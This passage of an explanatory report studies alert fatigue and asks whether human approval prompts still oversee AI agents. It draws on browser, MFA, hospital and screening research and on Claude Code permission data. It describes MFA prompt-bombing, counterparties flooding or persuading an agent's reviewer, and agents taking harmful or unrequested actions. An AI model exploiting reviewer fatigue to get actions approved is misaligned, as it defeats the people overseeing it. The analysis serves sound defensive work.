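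Firefox also avoided showing some warnings. When a reputable site contained material from a dangerous source, such as an infected advertisement, Chrome put a malware warning in front of the whole site, while Firefox removed the dangerous part and showed the rest. Akhawe and Felt suspect that Chrome's users often disbelieved these warnings because they trusted the site, which could explain why the click-through rate for Chrome's malware warning varied from 11% to 25% from week to week. An agent could strip an attachment from Norfield's message instead of asking whether to open it.

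A low click-through rate doesn't prove that people made the right choices, because Akhawe and Felt could not see which sites were dangerous. The Firefox figure for identity warnings is less certain than the others because it comes from about 11,000 warnings in test versions of the browser.

### How repetition dulls a warning

Psychologists use the term *habituation* for a response that weakens with repetition. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues looked for it with functional MRI, which tracks activity in different parts of the brain. Activity in visual areas dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning and kept falling with further viewings. It fell less when the warning changed its appearance.

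These sessions were short, so in 2018 Vance, Jenkins and colleagues followed 15 people through five daily scans for *Tuning Out Security Warnings*. Each participant saw 20 warnings that always looked the same and 20 that varied, for example with a red background or by growing as they appeared. Eye tracking showed that participants' eyes came to rest on an average of 9.1 points per image on the first day and 7.4 on the fifth. Attention recovered only partly overnight, and it fell more slowly for the warnings that varied.

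Vance and colleagues also ran a field experiment with 102 students to test whether people make worse decisions, which eye movements can't show. Every weekday for three weeks, the students chose three apps from an online store, installed them on their own phones and ranked them. Before each installation, the store listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers told the students to reject any app that requested permission to charge their credit card, delete their photos, record them at any time or sell their browsing data. The students had passed a quiz on these rules and risked losing course credit if they broke them too often.

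In the first days, the students rejected 87% of the forbidden apps. By the end, students whose warnings always looked the same rejected only 55%, while those whose warnings kept changing in appearance rejected 76%.

This happened with an average of fewer than five warnings a day, and more than a third of the warnings concerned a forbidden app. A reviewer can therefore become less careful even when prompts are few and many of them matter. Some of the decline may have occurred because the apps were safe, so students who accepted a forbidden one came to no harm and concluded that the rules didn't matter. But both groups had the same chance to learn this, so the difference between them suggests that attention played a large part.

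A similar decline would remove much of the benefit of asking the print shop's owner. Consider a $600 deposit to an unknown supplier, with a 2% chance of fraud. If the owner catches 87% of frauds, a prompt prevents an average loss of $10.44. If the owner catches 55%, it prevents $6.60, not much more than the $5 the prompt costs. Varying the prompt's appearance might keep the average loss prevented near $9, but nobody knows whether the effect would last for years.

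### Login prompts that an attacker can send

In 2022, attackers deliberately wore users down, which nobody was trying to do in the studies so far. They exploited a common form of account protection in which the login system, after a user enters a password, sends a prompt to the user's phone and opens the account only if the user approves. A thief with a stolen password can't get in without that approval, but can make the system send the prompt. CISA's *Implementing Number Matching in MFA Applications* (2022), a fact sheet from the US government's cybersecurity agency, explains that attackers send prompts repeatedly, sometimes by the hundred, until the user approves one by accident, out of annoyance, or in the belief that it is genuine.

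An attacker broke into Uber this way in September 2022. According to Uber's *Security update* (2022), the attacker had probably bought a contractor's password online and tried to log in repeatedly until the contractor accepted one of the resulting login prompts. From that account, the attacker reached several others and a number of internal tools. Fatigue was again only part of the explanation. Dark Reading reported that the attacker also messaged the contractor on WhatsApp, posing as technical support, and told the contractor to accept the prompt.

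Repeated prompts would help an attacker even if users never got tired, because the attacker needs only one approval. Suppose a user wrongly approves 2% of an attacker's prompts, and each decision is independent. The chance of approving at least one of 50 prompts is then 1 − 0.98<sup>50</sup>, or about 64%.

CISA recommends *number matching* for organisations that can't yet adopt a stronger login method. The login screen shows a number, and the user must type it into the phone instead of just tapping to approve. When an attacker is logging in, the user can't see the number, so an absent-minded tap no longer lets the attacker in, and sending more prompts doesn't help.

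CISA gives this reasoning but doesn't measure the effect. An attacker at the login screen can also see the number, so they could pose as technical support and tell the user what to type. SecurityWeek, reporting on CISA's advice, notes that number matching resists repeated prompts but remains vulnerable to phishing.

The print shop could use the same idea when a supplier asks for payment to a new bank account. The prompt would leave out the last four digits of the account number, and the owner would have to type them in after phoning the supplier on the number in her own files. If the prompt displayed the digits, she could just copy what a fraudster had sent.

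Number matching works because users know whether they are logging in. The print shop's owner can't be that sure about Norfield, and no number she could type would prove that the firm intends to deliver. The method can confirm that she has checked a particular fact, but someone still has to decide which fact is worth checking.

A counterparty, like the thief with a stolen password, can often influence how many prompts a reviewer gets. If every offer from a new supplier triggers a prompt, Norfield can send 50 slightly different offers and wait for the owner to approve one. After the owner refuses one offer, the agent should stop asking about any offer from Norfield until the owner reopens the matter. CISA similarly advises organisations to investigate login prompts that users refuse, because a refusal may mean that someone has stolen the password. The agent also needs a cap on total prompts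 about unknown suppliers, because a fraudster can return under a new name.

### What carries over to an agent's approval prompts

Approval prompts differ from alerts in a security operations centre mainly because the action doesn't go ahead if nobody responds. At Target, the attack continued while the alerts went unanswered. If the print shop's owner ignores a prompt about Norfield, her agent doesn't pay, and at worst she loses a discount. The danger is that she answers yes without reading, so the studies of browsers, apps and logins are better guides than those of analysts.

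The decline in attention with repetition very probably carries over to the owner, because it appeared in brain activity, eye movements and actual decisions. The percentages don't carry over, because the students in the app experiment had a list of four forbidden permissions and any violation was in plain view on the screen. The owner has no such list for Norfield's offer, which may read exactly like an honest one. She could miss most frauds from the first prompt, before she has had time to tire, and a prompt that changes colour would not help her. Security analysts can investigate a doubtful alert in logs and network records, but the owner often has only the prompt and a few minutes.

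Browser makers also write their own warnings, so a dangerous website cannot influence the wording, but an agent's prompt usually summarises the counterparty's message. If Norfield is dishonest, it can supply a convincing reason for the deposit, which the agent then repeats to the owner. None of the warning studies tested this. The closest case is the Uber contractor, who at first refused prompts that came without an explanation, then accepted one after a stranger gave a reason to.

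## What has alert fatigue done in medicine?

The warnings doctors see when they prescribe by computer resemble approval prompts more closely than most security alerts do. The software checks each order against a drug database and the patient's record. If a doctor orders codeine for a patient whose record lists an allergy to morphine, a related drug, the software may show an alert and hold the order. The doctor can then cancel the order, change it, or *override* the alert and proceed. Some systems ask for a reason for the override. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) reports that the most common reason at a hospital in Alabama was "Interaction noted, will take precautions".

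If an agent asks the print shop's owner whether to pay Norfield's deposit and she says yes, she is acting like a doctor who overrides an alert. The override rate in medicine therefore corresponds to the approval rate for agents.

### Where the figure of 49 to 96% comes from

Papers on alert fatigue often state that clinicians override 49 to 96% of alerts. The range comes from a review by van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006), *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry*, but later papers often credit it to another source. Massmann, Petry and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*, cite a 2014 review. Ye and Bronstein (2025), in *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, attribute it to a "landmark study" of drug interactions, though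 the original range also covers alerts about allergies, doses and duplicate orders.

The review found 17 papers, only nine of which gave figures, all published between 2000 and 2004. Van der Sijs's doctoral thesis, *Drug Safety Alerting in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2009), reprints the review in full, including the exceptions that the quoted range leaves out. In one hospital, doctors overrode only 27% of alerts about serious overdoses. Another study reported 35% for drug interactions, but the reviewers discounted this figure because the study had counted some interactions in a separate category. The override rate for the allergy alerts at the bottom of the range rose from 49% to 73% within five years.

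Newer override rates are no lower overall. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) reviewed 23 studies in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* and found override rates from 46 to 96%. Clinicians at two Saudi hospitals overrode 95% of 4.4 million alerts, according to *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*. Clinicians at the Alabama hospital overrode 98.9% of the 101,492 allergy alerts they received in 2023.

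### Why an override rate is not an error rate

An override is a mistake only if the doctor should have changed the order. Researchers measure how often overrides are mistakes by reading patients' charts for a sample of them and comparing the doctors' reasons with criteria based on published guidelines. Nanji and colleagues did this for outpatient alerts from 2009 to 2011. The first two columns of figures in the table come from Poly and colleagues. The last column is the override rate multiplied by the share of overrides that were inappropriate.

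| Type of alert | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | Alerts overridden inappropriately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 77% | 92% | 6% |
| Duplicate drug | 29% | 82% | 5% |
| Interaction between two drugs | 60% | 12% | 53% |
| Patient's age | 79% | 39% | 48% |
| Patient's kidney function | 78% | 12% | 69% |

Doctors overrode allergy alerts and kidney alerts at almost the same rate, but they were usually right to override the allergy alerts and usually wrong to override the kidney alerts. A hospital that looked only at override rates could not see this difference, and might switch off the kidney alerts instead of the allergy alerts.

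Nanji and colleagues later studied a 793-bed teaching hospital over three years. According to *73% of medication-related EHR alerts are overridden*, in Becker's Hospital Review, about 60% of overrides there were appropriate. Kidney alerts again stood out, with only 2.2% of overrides judged appropriate.

These judgments depend heavily on who makes them and which cases they see. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* judged 68% of interaction alert overrides in primary care appropriate, compared with 12% in the outpatient study, which covered the same three years. Its 496 cases came from the 62 clinicians who overrode alerts most often, which might have been expected to lower the share judged appropriate. Across the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, that share ranged from 0 to 95% for interaction alerts. Reviewers within a study usually agreed, so the differences probably come from the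 criteria, the alerts and the patients.

Even inappropriate overrides often do no harm. In three early studies that van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed, 2.3 to 6% of overrides preceded an adverse event, in which a drug harmed the patient. Two of the studies also assessed whether heeding the alert would have prevented the event. It would have done so for 0.8% of overrides in one and for none in the other. But there are so many alerts that even a small share can mean many harmed patients, and Masud and colleagues cite research linking inappropriate overrides to a sixfold increase in the risk of adverse drug events.

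A high share of appropriate overrides doesn't prove that doctors read the alerts. If 92% of allergy alerts deserve to be overridden, a doctor who dismisses all of them unread will be right 92% of the time. Doctors in the Alabama data seem to do something like this. They overrode 98.5% of alerts about potentially life-threatening allergic reactions and 98.9% of alerts about milder ones. Doctors also told the researchers informally that they often expect an alert and pick a meaningless reason for overriding it, such as the default.

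Doctors had reason to override the alerts. Only 9.7% were for the exact drug listed in the patient's allergy record, while the rest were for related drugs. In 70% of cases the patient had already received the drug that set off the alert, and in 52% they had received it after the hospital recorded the allergy. Masud and colleagues suggest that the software could perhaps safely suppress 52 to 70% of the alerts. But they caution that if doctors override every alert by habit, a previous dose may only show that someone ignored an earlier alert. The hospital would need to check whether the patient tolerated the drug.

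### Too many alerts, or the same alert too often?

Alert fatigue could have at least two causes. Clinicians may receive more information than they can sort through, or they may stop responding to an alert because they have seen it many times. A hospital would respond to the first by removing useless alerts, and to the second by replacing old alerts or changing how they look.

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested both explanations with records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. Between January 2010 and June 2013, these clinicians received about 1.27 million reminders (to offer a vaccine or order a test, for instance) and 326,000 drug alerts. They accepted fewer than 1% of the drug alerts, which left little room for that rate to fall. The clearest results therefore concern the reminders.

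For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given one. A clinician who accepted 20% of reminders at one per visit would therefore accept 14% at two. If the extra reminders caused the drop, adding more would soon stop increasing the number accepted. Over 100 visits, this clinician would accept 20 reminders at one per visit, 28 at two, 29 at three, and 27 at four.

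Repetition separately reduced acceptance. About a quarter of reminders repeated one that the same clinician had already received for the same patient that year. Acceptance fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of repeats. Clinicians who had overridden a reminder the first time overrode 88% of its repeats, and 99.9% for drug alerts.

Clinicians with more patients or visits accepted about as many reminders as others did, which suggests that the number and quality of alerts matter more than general workload. This doesn't contradict the earlier calculation about reviewers' time, because clinicians with more patients may also have worked longer hours.

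Ancker and colleagues found no evidence that clinicians grew tired of a particular alert. Acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one of six new reminders, a flu vaccine reminder for older patients. The likely reason is that more patients had been vaccinated elsewhere as the season went on. But six is a small sample, and these clinicians typically received thousands of reminders a year, so they may already have been tired of them when the new ones arrived. Ancker and colleagues also mention an earlier experiment in which responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Together with the habituation in the phone-app experiment, this decline is good reason to think that both causes operate.

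The study was also observational. Clinicians with sicker patients get more reminders and have less time for each, and the researchers could only partly adjust for this.

The timing of an alert also matters. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, one participant described opening a patient's chart "with a very specific goal" and getting an alert about something else. This suggests that the print shop's owner should get a question about Norfield's deposit when she is dealing with orders, unless the offer is about to expire.

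### Alarms at the bedside

Monitors in intensive care units sound an alarm when a patient's heart rate, oxygen level or other vital sign leaves a set range. An alarm is *actionable* if it calls for someone to intervene within a certain time. Fewer than 23% of intensive care alarms are actionable, according to *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets*. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* reports that 72 to 99% of alarms in earlier studies needed no action.

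Many of these alarms are accurate. *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* mentions research in which 70.8% of alarms were valid and only 15.3% were false. A patient's oxygen level may drop and then recover within seconds, before a nurse could do anything. A more accurate sensor would not remove such alarms, as with the benign triggers in security.

Clinical alarms are far more frequent than prescribing alerts. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* reports 150 to 400 alarms per patient per day, and *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework* reports about 820. At 820, a nurse with two patients would hear more than one alarm a minute on average.

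Nurses with alert fatigue respond more slowly or turn alarms off. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviewed 48 studies of alerts from wearable monitors, of which 30 reported mainly negative effects. Some hospitals disabled alarms because these had exhausted their nurses in the past. Similarly, an agent's user may tire of permission prompts and allow everything, which removes the useful prompts along with the useless ones.

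Patients have died after staff missed or silenced alarms. *Translation and psychometric evaluation of the Chinese version*, a paper on an alarm fatigue questionnaire, cites 566 alarm-related deaths in databases kept by the US Food and Drug Administration and the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals. The number is at best a rough guide, because hospitals don't report every such death and a death that involves an alarm can have other causes, such as a faulty monitor or too few nurses, but it does show that the danger is real. The Joint Commission made alarm safety a national goal for hospitals in 2014.

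A bedside alarm only notifies staff, whereas an approval prompt also holds an action until someone answers. The alarm-related deaths are therefore a better guide to what could happen if an agent acted first and notified its owner afterwards.

### Do stronger alerts get more attention?

Hospitals can reserve their most forceful alerts for the greatest dangers. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-level system at an eye, ear, nose and throat hospital in Shanghai. The system flagged 123,914 outpatient and emergency prescriptions in 2024.

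| Level | What the doctor had to do | Prescriptions flagged | Prescriptions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Nothing | 52,146 | 517 (1.0%) |
| Warning | Revise the prescription or give a reason | 68,341 | 37,039 (54.2%) |
| Mandatory | Revise the prescription | 3,427 | 3,321 (96.9%) |

The 96.9% figure is a very poor measure of doctors' attention. Under the hospital's rules, a doctor could not issue a prescription at the mandatory level without revising it, so the expected figure was 100% even if no doctor read the alerts. The paper doesn't explain how the other 106 prescriptions got through. Tang and colleagues excluded the alert level from their statistical analysis "to avoid tautology", but their conclusion still presents the difference between mandatory alerts and reminders as support for tiered alerts.

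The other two figures are more informative because doctors had a choice. They ignored nearly all reminders but stopped about half of the prescriptions that drew a warning. Having to give a reason for overriding a warning may have made them think, or may just have made it easier to revise the prescription. Warnings and reminders also covered different problems. Most errors in dose or frequency, which are easy to correct, drew a warning. The hospital had downgraded prescriptions for unapproved uses to reminders because it considered them low-risk, so many doctors may have been right to ignore those.

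A mandatory alert is really a block, and its value depends on whether the rule behind it is right. The study didn't measure how many of the stopped prescriptions would have harmed patients, or how many patients went without a suitable drug.

Pharmacists could also review prescriptions at the warning level if the doctor gave a reason and a pharmacist was online. If the pharmacist didn't respond within 30 seconds, the system issued the prescription automatically. Pharmacists reviewed only 1,384 prescriptions, and time ran out on 295 of those. When a pharmacist disapproved and the doctor disagreed, the doctor could still issue the prescription, and did so in 58 of 60 cases. An AI agent that went ahead whenever its reviewer was slow would similarly lose much of the protection that review provides.

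One change at this hospital shows that doctors will respond to a new alert if it is useful. Children aged 3 to 11 should get one spray per nostril of a certain nasal drug, but the ordering software suggested two. The checking software read "two" as the total for both nostrils and raised no alert. Before pharmacists corrected the rule in April 2024, the software flagged two to four prescriptions for this drug a month. In May it flagged 3,022. Over the year, doctors stopped 85% of the flagged prescriptions.

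The additional alerts don't seem to have made doctors pay less attention to the others. Doctors stopped 22% of all flagged prescriptions in March, before the correction, and 40% in May. If they stopped 85% of the nasal spray prescriptions in May, they stopped about 24% of the rest, slightly more than in March. Two months of data from one hospital can't settle the question, but they suggest that the quality of added alerts matters as well as their number.

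### An alert that doctors kept heeding

Override rates don't always rise with time. Massmann and colleagues examined alerts about common painkillers, such as ibuprofen, at Sanford Health, a US health system. Some patients have a gene variant that makes them break down these drugs slowly, which may increase the risk of side effects such as bleeding. When a doctor ordered one of these drugs for such a patient, the alert showed an explanation of the problem, an option to remove the order, and a suggested alternative painkiller that the variant doesn't affect.

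The system showed 2,361 of these alerts between May 2020 and December 2024. Doctors overrode 40% of them in the first year, then 36%, 34%, 38% and 40% in the following years. The differences between years were not statistically significant, and even the highest rate is well below the usual range.

Override rates varied widely by specialty. Emergency doctors overrode 4% of the alerts, doctors treating hospital inpatients 14%, those in family and internal medicine 52%, and rheumatologists 57%. Much of this variation may reflect differences between their patients. Doctors accepted 96% of alerts for patients who had never been prescribed one of these drugs, but overrode 60% for patients who had. Rheumatologists often treat people who have taken such painkillers for years, and a doctor who knows that a patient tolerates a drug has less reason to stop it. But even after allowing for earlier prescriptions,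 primary care doctors were more likely than others to override alerts.

The alert had several advantages. It concerned a fact about the patient that the doctor might not know, it offered an alternative, and Sanford had trained its clinicians in genetics. It was also rare, with about 42 alerts a month across the health system. Most doctors probably didn't see it often enough to tire of it, so the study supports keeping alerts rare and specific but doesn't show that people can stay attentive to a frequent alert.

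Accepting an alert isn't always good for the patient either. Doctors most often responded by removing the painkiller without ordering another drug, and some ordered an opioid, which has its own risks. Massmann and colleagues had no data on how the patients fared.

### What happens when hospitals remove alerts?

A few alerts often cause much of the problem. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) examined about 1,500 kinds of alert that interrupted staff at Mayo Clinic, excluding those for drug interactions and allergies. Eleven of them accounted for nearly half of all overrides. Staff overrode these 11 about 95% of the time, compared with 75% for the rest.

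An expert panel looked at eight of the 11 alerts and found that four existed to meet regulatory requirements. Others had design faults. An alert about suicidal patients went off for any diagnosis of depression on a patient's long-term problem list, even if the patient was in hospital for something else. Another prompted doctors to verify a patient's allergies before the nurse or pharmacist had done their part. Mayo could fix these faults without losing any protection, though the paper doesn't report what happened to attention afterwards.

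Direct evidence on removing alerts is limited. Ancker and colleagues cite a before-and-after study at a children's hospital, where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after the hospital retired irrelevant alerts. The rate could have fallen this much even if pharmacists treated the remaining alerts exactly as before. Suppose they receive 1,000 alerts, override 930 and accept 70. If the hospital then retires 500 alerts that they always override, they will override 430 of the remaining 500, which is 86%.

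Ye and Bronstein describe a hospital that cut its alerts by 75% after a review found 92% of them clinically insignificant. They write that acceptance improved but give no figures for acceptance or harm. In April 2023, Sanford stopped showing painkiller alerts in surgical areas to reduce fatigue. Its override rate did not fall in the following year, but surgeons had overridden relatively few alerts, so removing theirs may have raised the average.

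Clinicians may not agree on which alerts to remove. Van der Sijs asked doctors and hospital pharmacists in Rotterdam whether the hospital could safely switch off 24 frequently overridden drug interaction alerts for everyone. The chapter on this study has the phrase "limited opportunities for doing it safely" in its title. When the hospital instead added the seriousness of each interaction to the alert text, doctors were better informed but overrode more alerts. That may have been an improvement if the extra overrides were for minor interactions.

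Removing useless alerts plausibly improves attention to the others, and the results on reminders support this, but these studies don't establish it. A better test would count the dangerous orders that get through before and after the change, including those that the retired alerts would have caught. A hospital can do this by having the software record an alert without showing it. In Mayo's system, 93% of alert events already interrupted no one, because they were passive or not displayed at all. A company could likewise keep a retired trigger running silently and check whether the actions it would have flagged were harmful.

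### What a doctor knows and a reviewer may not

Many overrides are appropriate because the doctor knows something the software doesn't take into account. In *Overrides of medication alerts in ambulatory care*, the odds that a clinician would accept an interaction alert were 97% lower if the patient had received the drug before. Doctors can also ask the patient, order a blood test or watch for side effects. "Will monitor" was among the most common reasons for overriding in the studies Poly and colleagues reviewed.

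The print shop's owner is in a similar position with a supplier she has used for years. She may know that its prices always drop in January, which gives her good reason to approve an unusually cheap offer. She has no such knowledge about Norfield, and an employee who answers prompts for dozens of shops may know nothing about either the supplier or the shop. If these reviewers approve 95% of prompts, they can't justify that rate by what they know about the case, as doctors sometimes can. The prompt would have to supply the missing knowledge, for example by listing Norfield's earlier deliveries and what other customers say about it.

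The finding on repeated alerts applies more easily to agents. If the owner has approved a $300 order from Norfield, she will probably approve an identical one next month, and asking her again will probably make her less attentive to other prompts. The agent could record her approval instead of asking again, just as the hospital software could record that a patient has tolerated a drug.

But a dishonest supplier, unlike a drug, might change its behaviour because no one is checking it any more. The agent should therefore apply a remembered approval only to orders of the same kind and size, paid to the same bank account, and ask the owner again when any of these changes.

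## Does a reviewer who approves nearly everything still provide oversight?

An approval rate alone shows very little about how well a reviewer catches dangerous actions. Suppose a reviewer gets 1,000 prompts, five of which are for dangerous actions. A reviewer who refuses those five and 25 harmless ones approves 97% of the prompts and stops every dangerous action. A reviewer who refuses 30 prompts at random also approves 97%, but stops an average of only 0.15 dangerous actions.

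A high approval rate shows that a reviewer is missing dangerous actions only when such actions are common. If 10% of prompts are for dangerous actions, a reviewer who approves 97% of prompts and refuses 3% can catch at most 30% of the dangerous actions. If less than 3% of prompts are for dangerous actions, as is probably true for most agents, the same reviewer could be catching anywhere from none to all of them.

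A rising approval rate is also hard to interpret. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. As the reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the share of reviews in which they asked for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. They may have become less careful, but the code may also have improved. To separate these explanations, the study looked at 108 reviewers who had reviewed more than one agent's code, because an improvement in one agent's code should raise approval for that agent alone. This comparison can't rule out that all the agents improved at once.

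To tell a careful reviewer from a careless one, someone has to know which actions were dangerous and count how many of them the reviewer refused.

### How many dangerous commands do people refuse?

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask users for permission before it runs commands on their computers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents to them.

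For the test, a research vendor hired 1,053 testers for what they knew only as a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no damage because only the text of the prompt had changed. Anthropic then compared the testers' answers with those of a classifier, an AI model that can block a command without asking the user. The company published the totals and the counts for the two kinds of disagreement, and the other numbers in the table are calculated from these.

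| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 (86.4%) |
| Total | 937 (89.0%) | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers would have added almost nothing as a second check behind the classifier. They refused only six of the 116 commands it missed, which would have raised the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

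Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people. Testers who got through 50 prompts may have been hastier from the start, in which case fatigue explains only part of the difference. The worked example about Norfield's deposit used the overall rate of 13.6% and the late rate of 5% for a less careful owner.

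The testers were probably not clicking entirely at random. If they refused ordinary commands as often as Claude Code's users do, about 3% of the time, they were 4.5 times as likely to refuse a dangerous command as an ordinary one. Late in a session, they were only 1.7 times as likely. But ordinary users differ from the testers because they work on their own projects and sometimes refuse a safe command when they want the agent to do something else. The right comparison would be with how often the testers themselves refused harmless commands, but Anthropic doesn't report that.

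A ratio of 4.5 is too low for the print shop, whose owner needed a ratio of nearly ten in the envelope example. With rates of 13.6% and 3%, asking her would save an average of $5.44 but lose $11.76 in discounts, not counting her time. Programmers can tolerate a lower ratio because a wrongly refused command does them little harm, as the agent can usually propose another.

The study may understate how careful people are with their own work because the testers, like participants in the early browser studies, had an artificial task and nothing of their own to lose. But they knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic had an interest in the result, since it had built the classifier and published the study to explain why the classifier would replace most prompts by default.

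Its data from real use show the same pattern but are weaker evidence. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. A model graded the harm. Users had also mostly chosen their own setting, so the two groups may have given the agent different kinds of work.

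People did much better in another experiment, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). In its initial sample, 34 participants answered permission prompts that included seven actions going beyond what the task required. They refused about 60% of these actions, approving 96 of 238 (40.3%). This suggests that the 13.6% detection rate is not a fixed limit on what people can do. The two experiments differ in many ways, but it probably matters that these participants saw several bad actions and the testers saw only one.

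### Users who avoid the prompts

A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission prompts switched off. 62% of users have used that setting or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the text commands that control a computer. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that allows certain shell commands without a prompt. Many of these rules let the agent run any Python program, which means it can do almost anything.

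If reviewers catch 13.6% of the dangerous commands they see, but see no commands in a quarter of sessions, they catch about 10% overall, assuming dangerous commands are equally common in both kinds of session. The approval rate also excludes users who switch prompts off, because it counts only the prompts that someone answered.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, often because the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run a script called "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. The reports can't show how risky automatic approval is, because people rarely report sessions in which nothing went wrong.

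Some users who switch prompts off still supervise the agent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that experienced users auto-approve actions more often but also interrupt the agent more often. They seem to watch the work and step in when it goes wrong. This can work for a programmer who can restore an earlier version of a file, but the print shop's owner would see Norfield's deposit only after it had left her account.

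### Why people miss rare dangers

The habituation described earlier comes from seeing many warnings. People also miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare, even if they review the same number of cases. Wolfe and colleagues showed this in 2005 with an artificial baggage-screening task. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that the share of targets volunteers missed quadrupled when the share of bags containing a target was cut from 50% to 1%.

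Later studies found the same effect in trained radiologists and airport security officers. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40% or more of rare targets, and that miss rates reach 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners. Rarity alone doesn't explain the professionals' miss rates, because their images are also hard to read. But their targets are very rare. In North American breast screening, for example, only three or four women in every 1,000 have cancer, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*.

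People may miss rare targets because they expect to find nothing and stop looking sooner, because they get used to pressing the "nothing here" button and press it before they have finished deciding, or because they are bored. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search 1,420 screens each for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared on 10% of screens for one group and on 50% for the other. After a quarter of the screens, participants said whether they had been thinking about something else. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the effect of rarity, although this result depends on people reporting their own thoughts accurately.

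The effect is hard to remove. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several remedies that failed in earlier studies, including filming the searchers, showing them which parts of the screen they hadn't looked at, and making them wait before answering. The failure of forced waiting suggests that making the print shop's owner wait before pressing "approve" may not help much. Planted targets worked better. Becker and colleagues mixed 50 extra screens that all contained a target into 250 ordinary ones and gave feedback after each extra screen. Participants then found more of the rare targets in the ordinary screens. In a further experiment, they improved mainly at finding targets like the planted ones, so planting fake invoices might not make the owner better at noticing a suspicious request for customer data.

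A reviewer reading an approval prompt usually has to judge a dangerous command that is in plain view, rather than find one hidden in a picture. Nobody has measured how strongly the rarity of dangerous commands affects that kind of judgment, but expecting an action to be harmless and pressing a button out of habit could affect both tasks.

If the effect does carry over, it is another reason to prefer a narrow trigger. In the earlier comparison, 29% of the narrow trigger's prompts were harmful, compared with only 4% of the broad trigger's, so reviewers of the broad trigger's prompts would do worse even with unlimited time. Reviewers would also get worse as agents get safer, because an owner whose agent proposes a harmful payment once a year has almost no reason to expect one.

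### Deferring to the agent

People show *automation bias* when they defer to an automated system and look less carefully themselves. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) describes two kinds of error it causes. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system raised no alert. The print shop's owner would make one if she noticed an odd charge from a regular supplier but ignored it because her agent hadn't asked about it. In an error of commission, a person follows the system's advice despite evidence against it. The owner would make one if she approved Norfield's deposit even though the prompt showed a bank account in another company's name.

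Green cites a London trial of live facial recognition in which police judged the computer's matches correct three times as often as they actually were. Green also reports that American judges often override algorithms that estimate a defendant's risk, typically by detaining people the algorithm recommended releasing, and that these overrides are often harsher when the defendant is Black. A reviewer who rejects many proposals is therefore not necessarily a good one.

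Approval prompts may encourage deference because they present a decision the agent has already made. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. The agent could instead show the owner Norfield's offer and ask what she wants to do before giving its recommendation, though this would take more of her time.

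Reviewers can also miss defects even when they work hard. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people overseeing AI agents that wrote code. The participants ran tests and inspected the results, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks, even though their success at finding defects varied a lot. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), Mittal, Neville and colleagues asked 73 experienced users about the ways agents fail, and the users rated the more severe failures as harder to notice. These ratings are opinions, and users can't easily judge failures they have never noticed.

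### A court that approves nearly everything

A reviewer who refuses few requests can still prevent harm if applicants improve or withdraw weak ones before a decision. One example is the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which decides in secret whether the government may wiretap or search suspected agents of foreign powers. Press reports have often put its approval rate above 99%.

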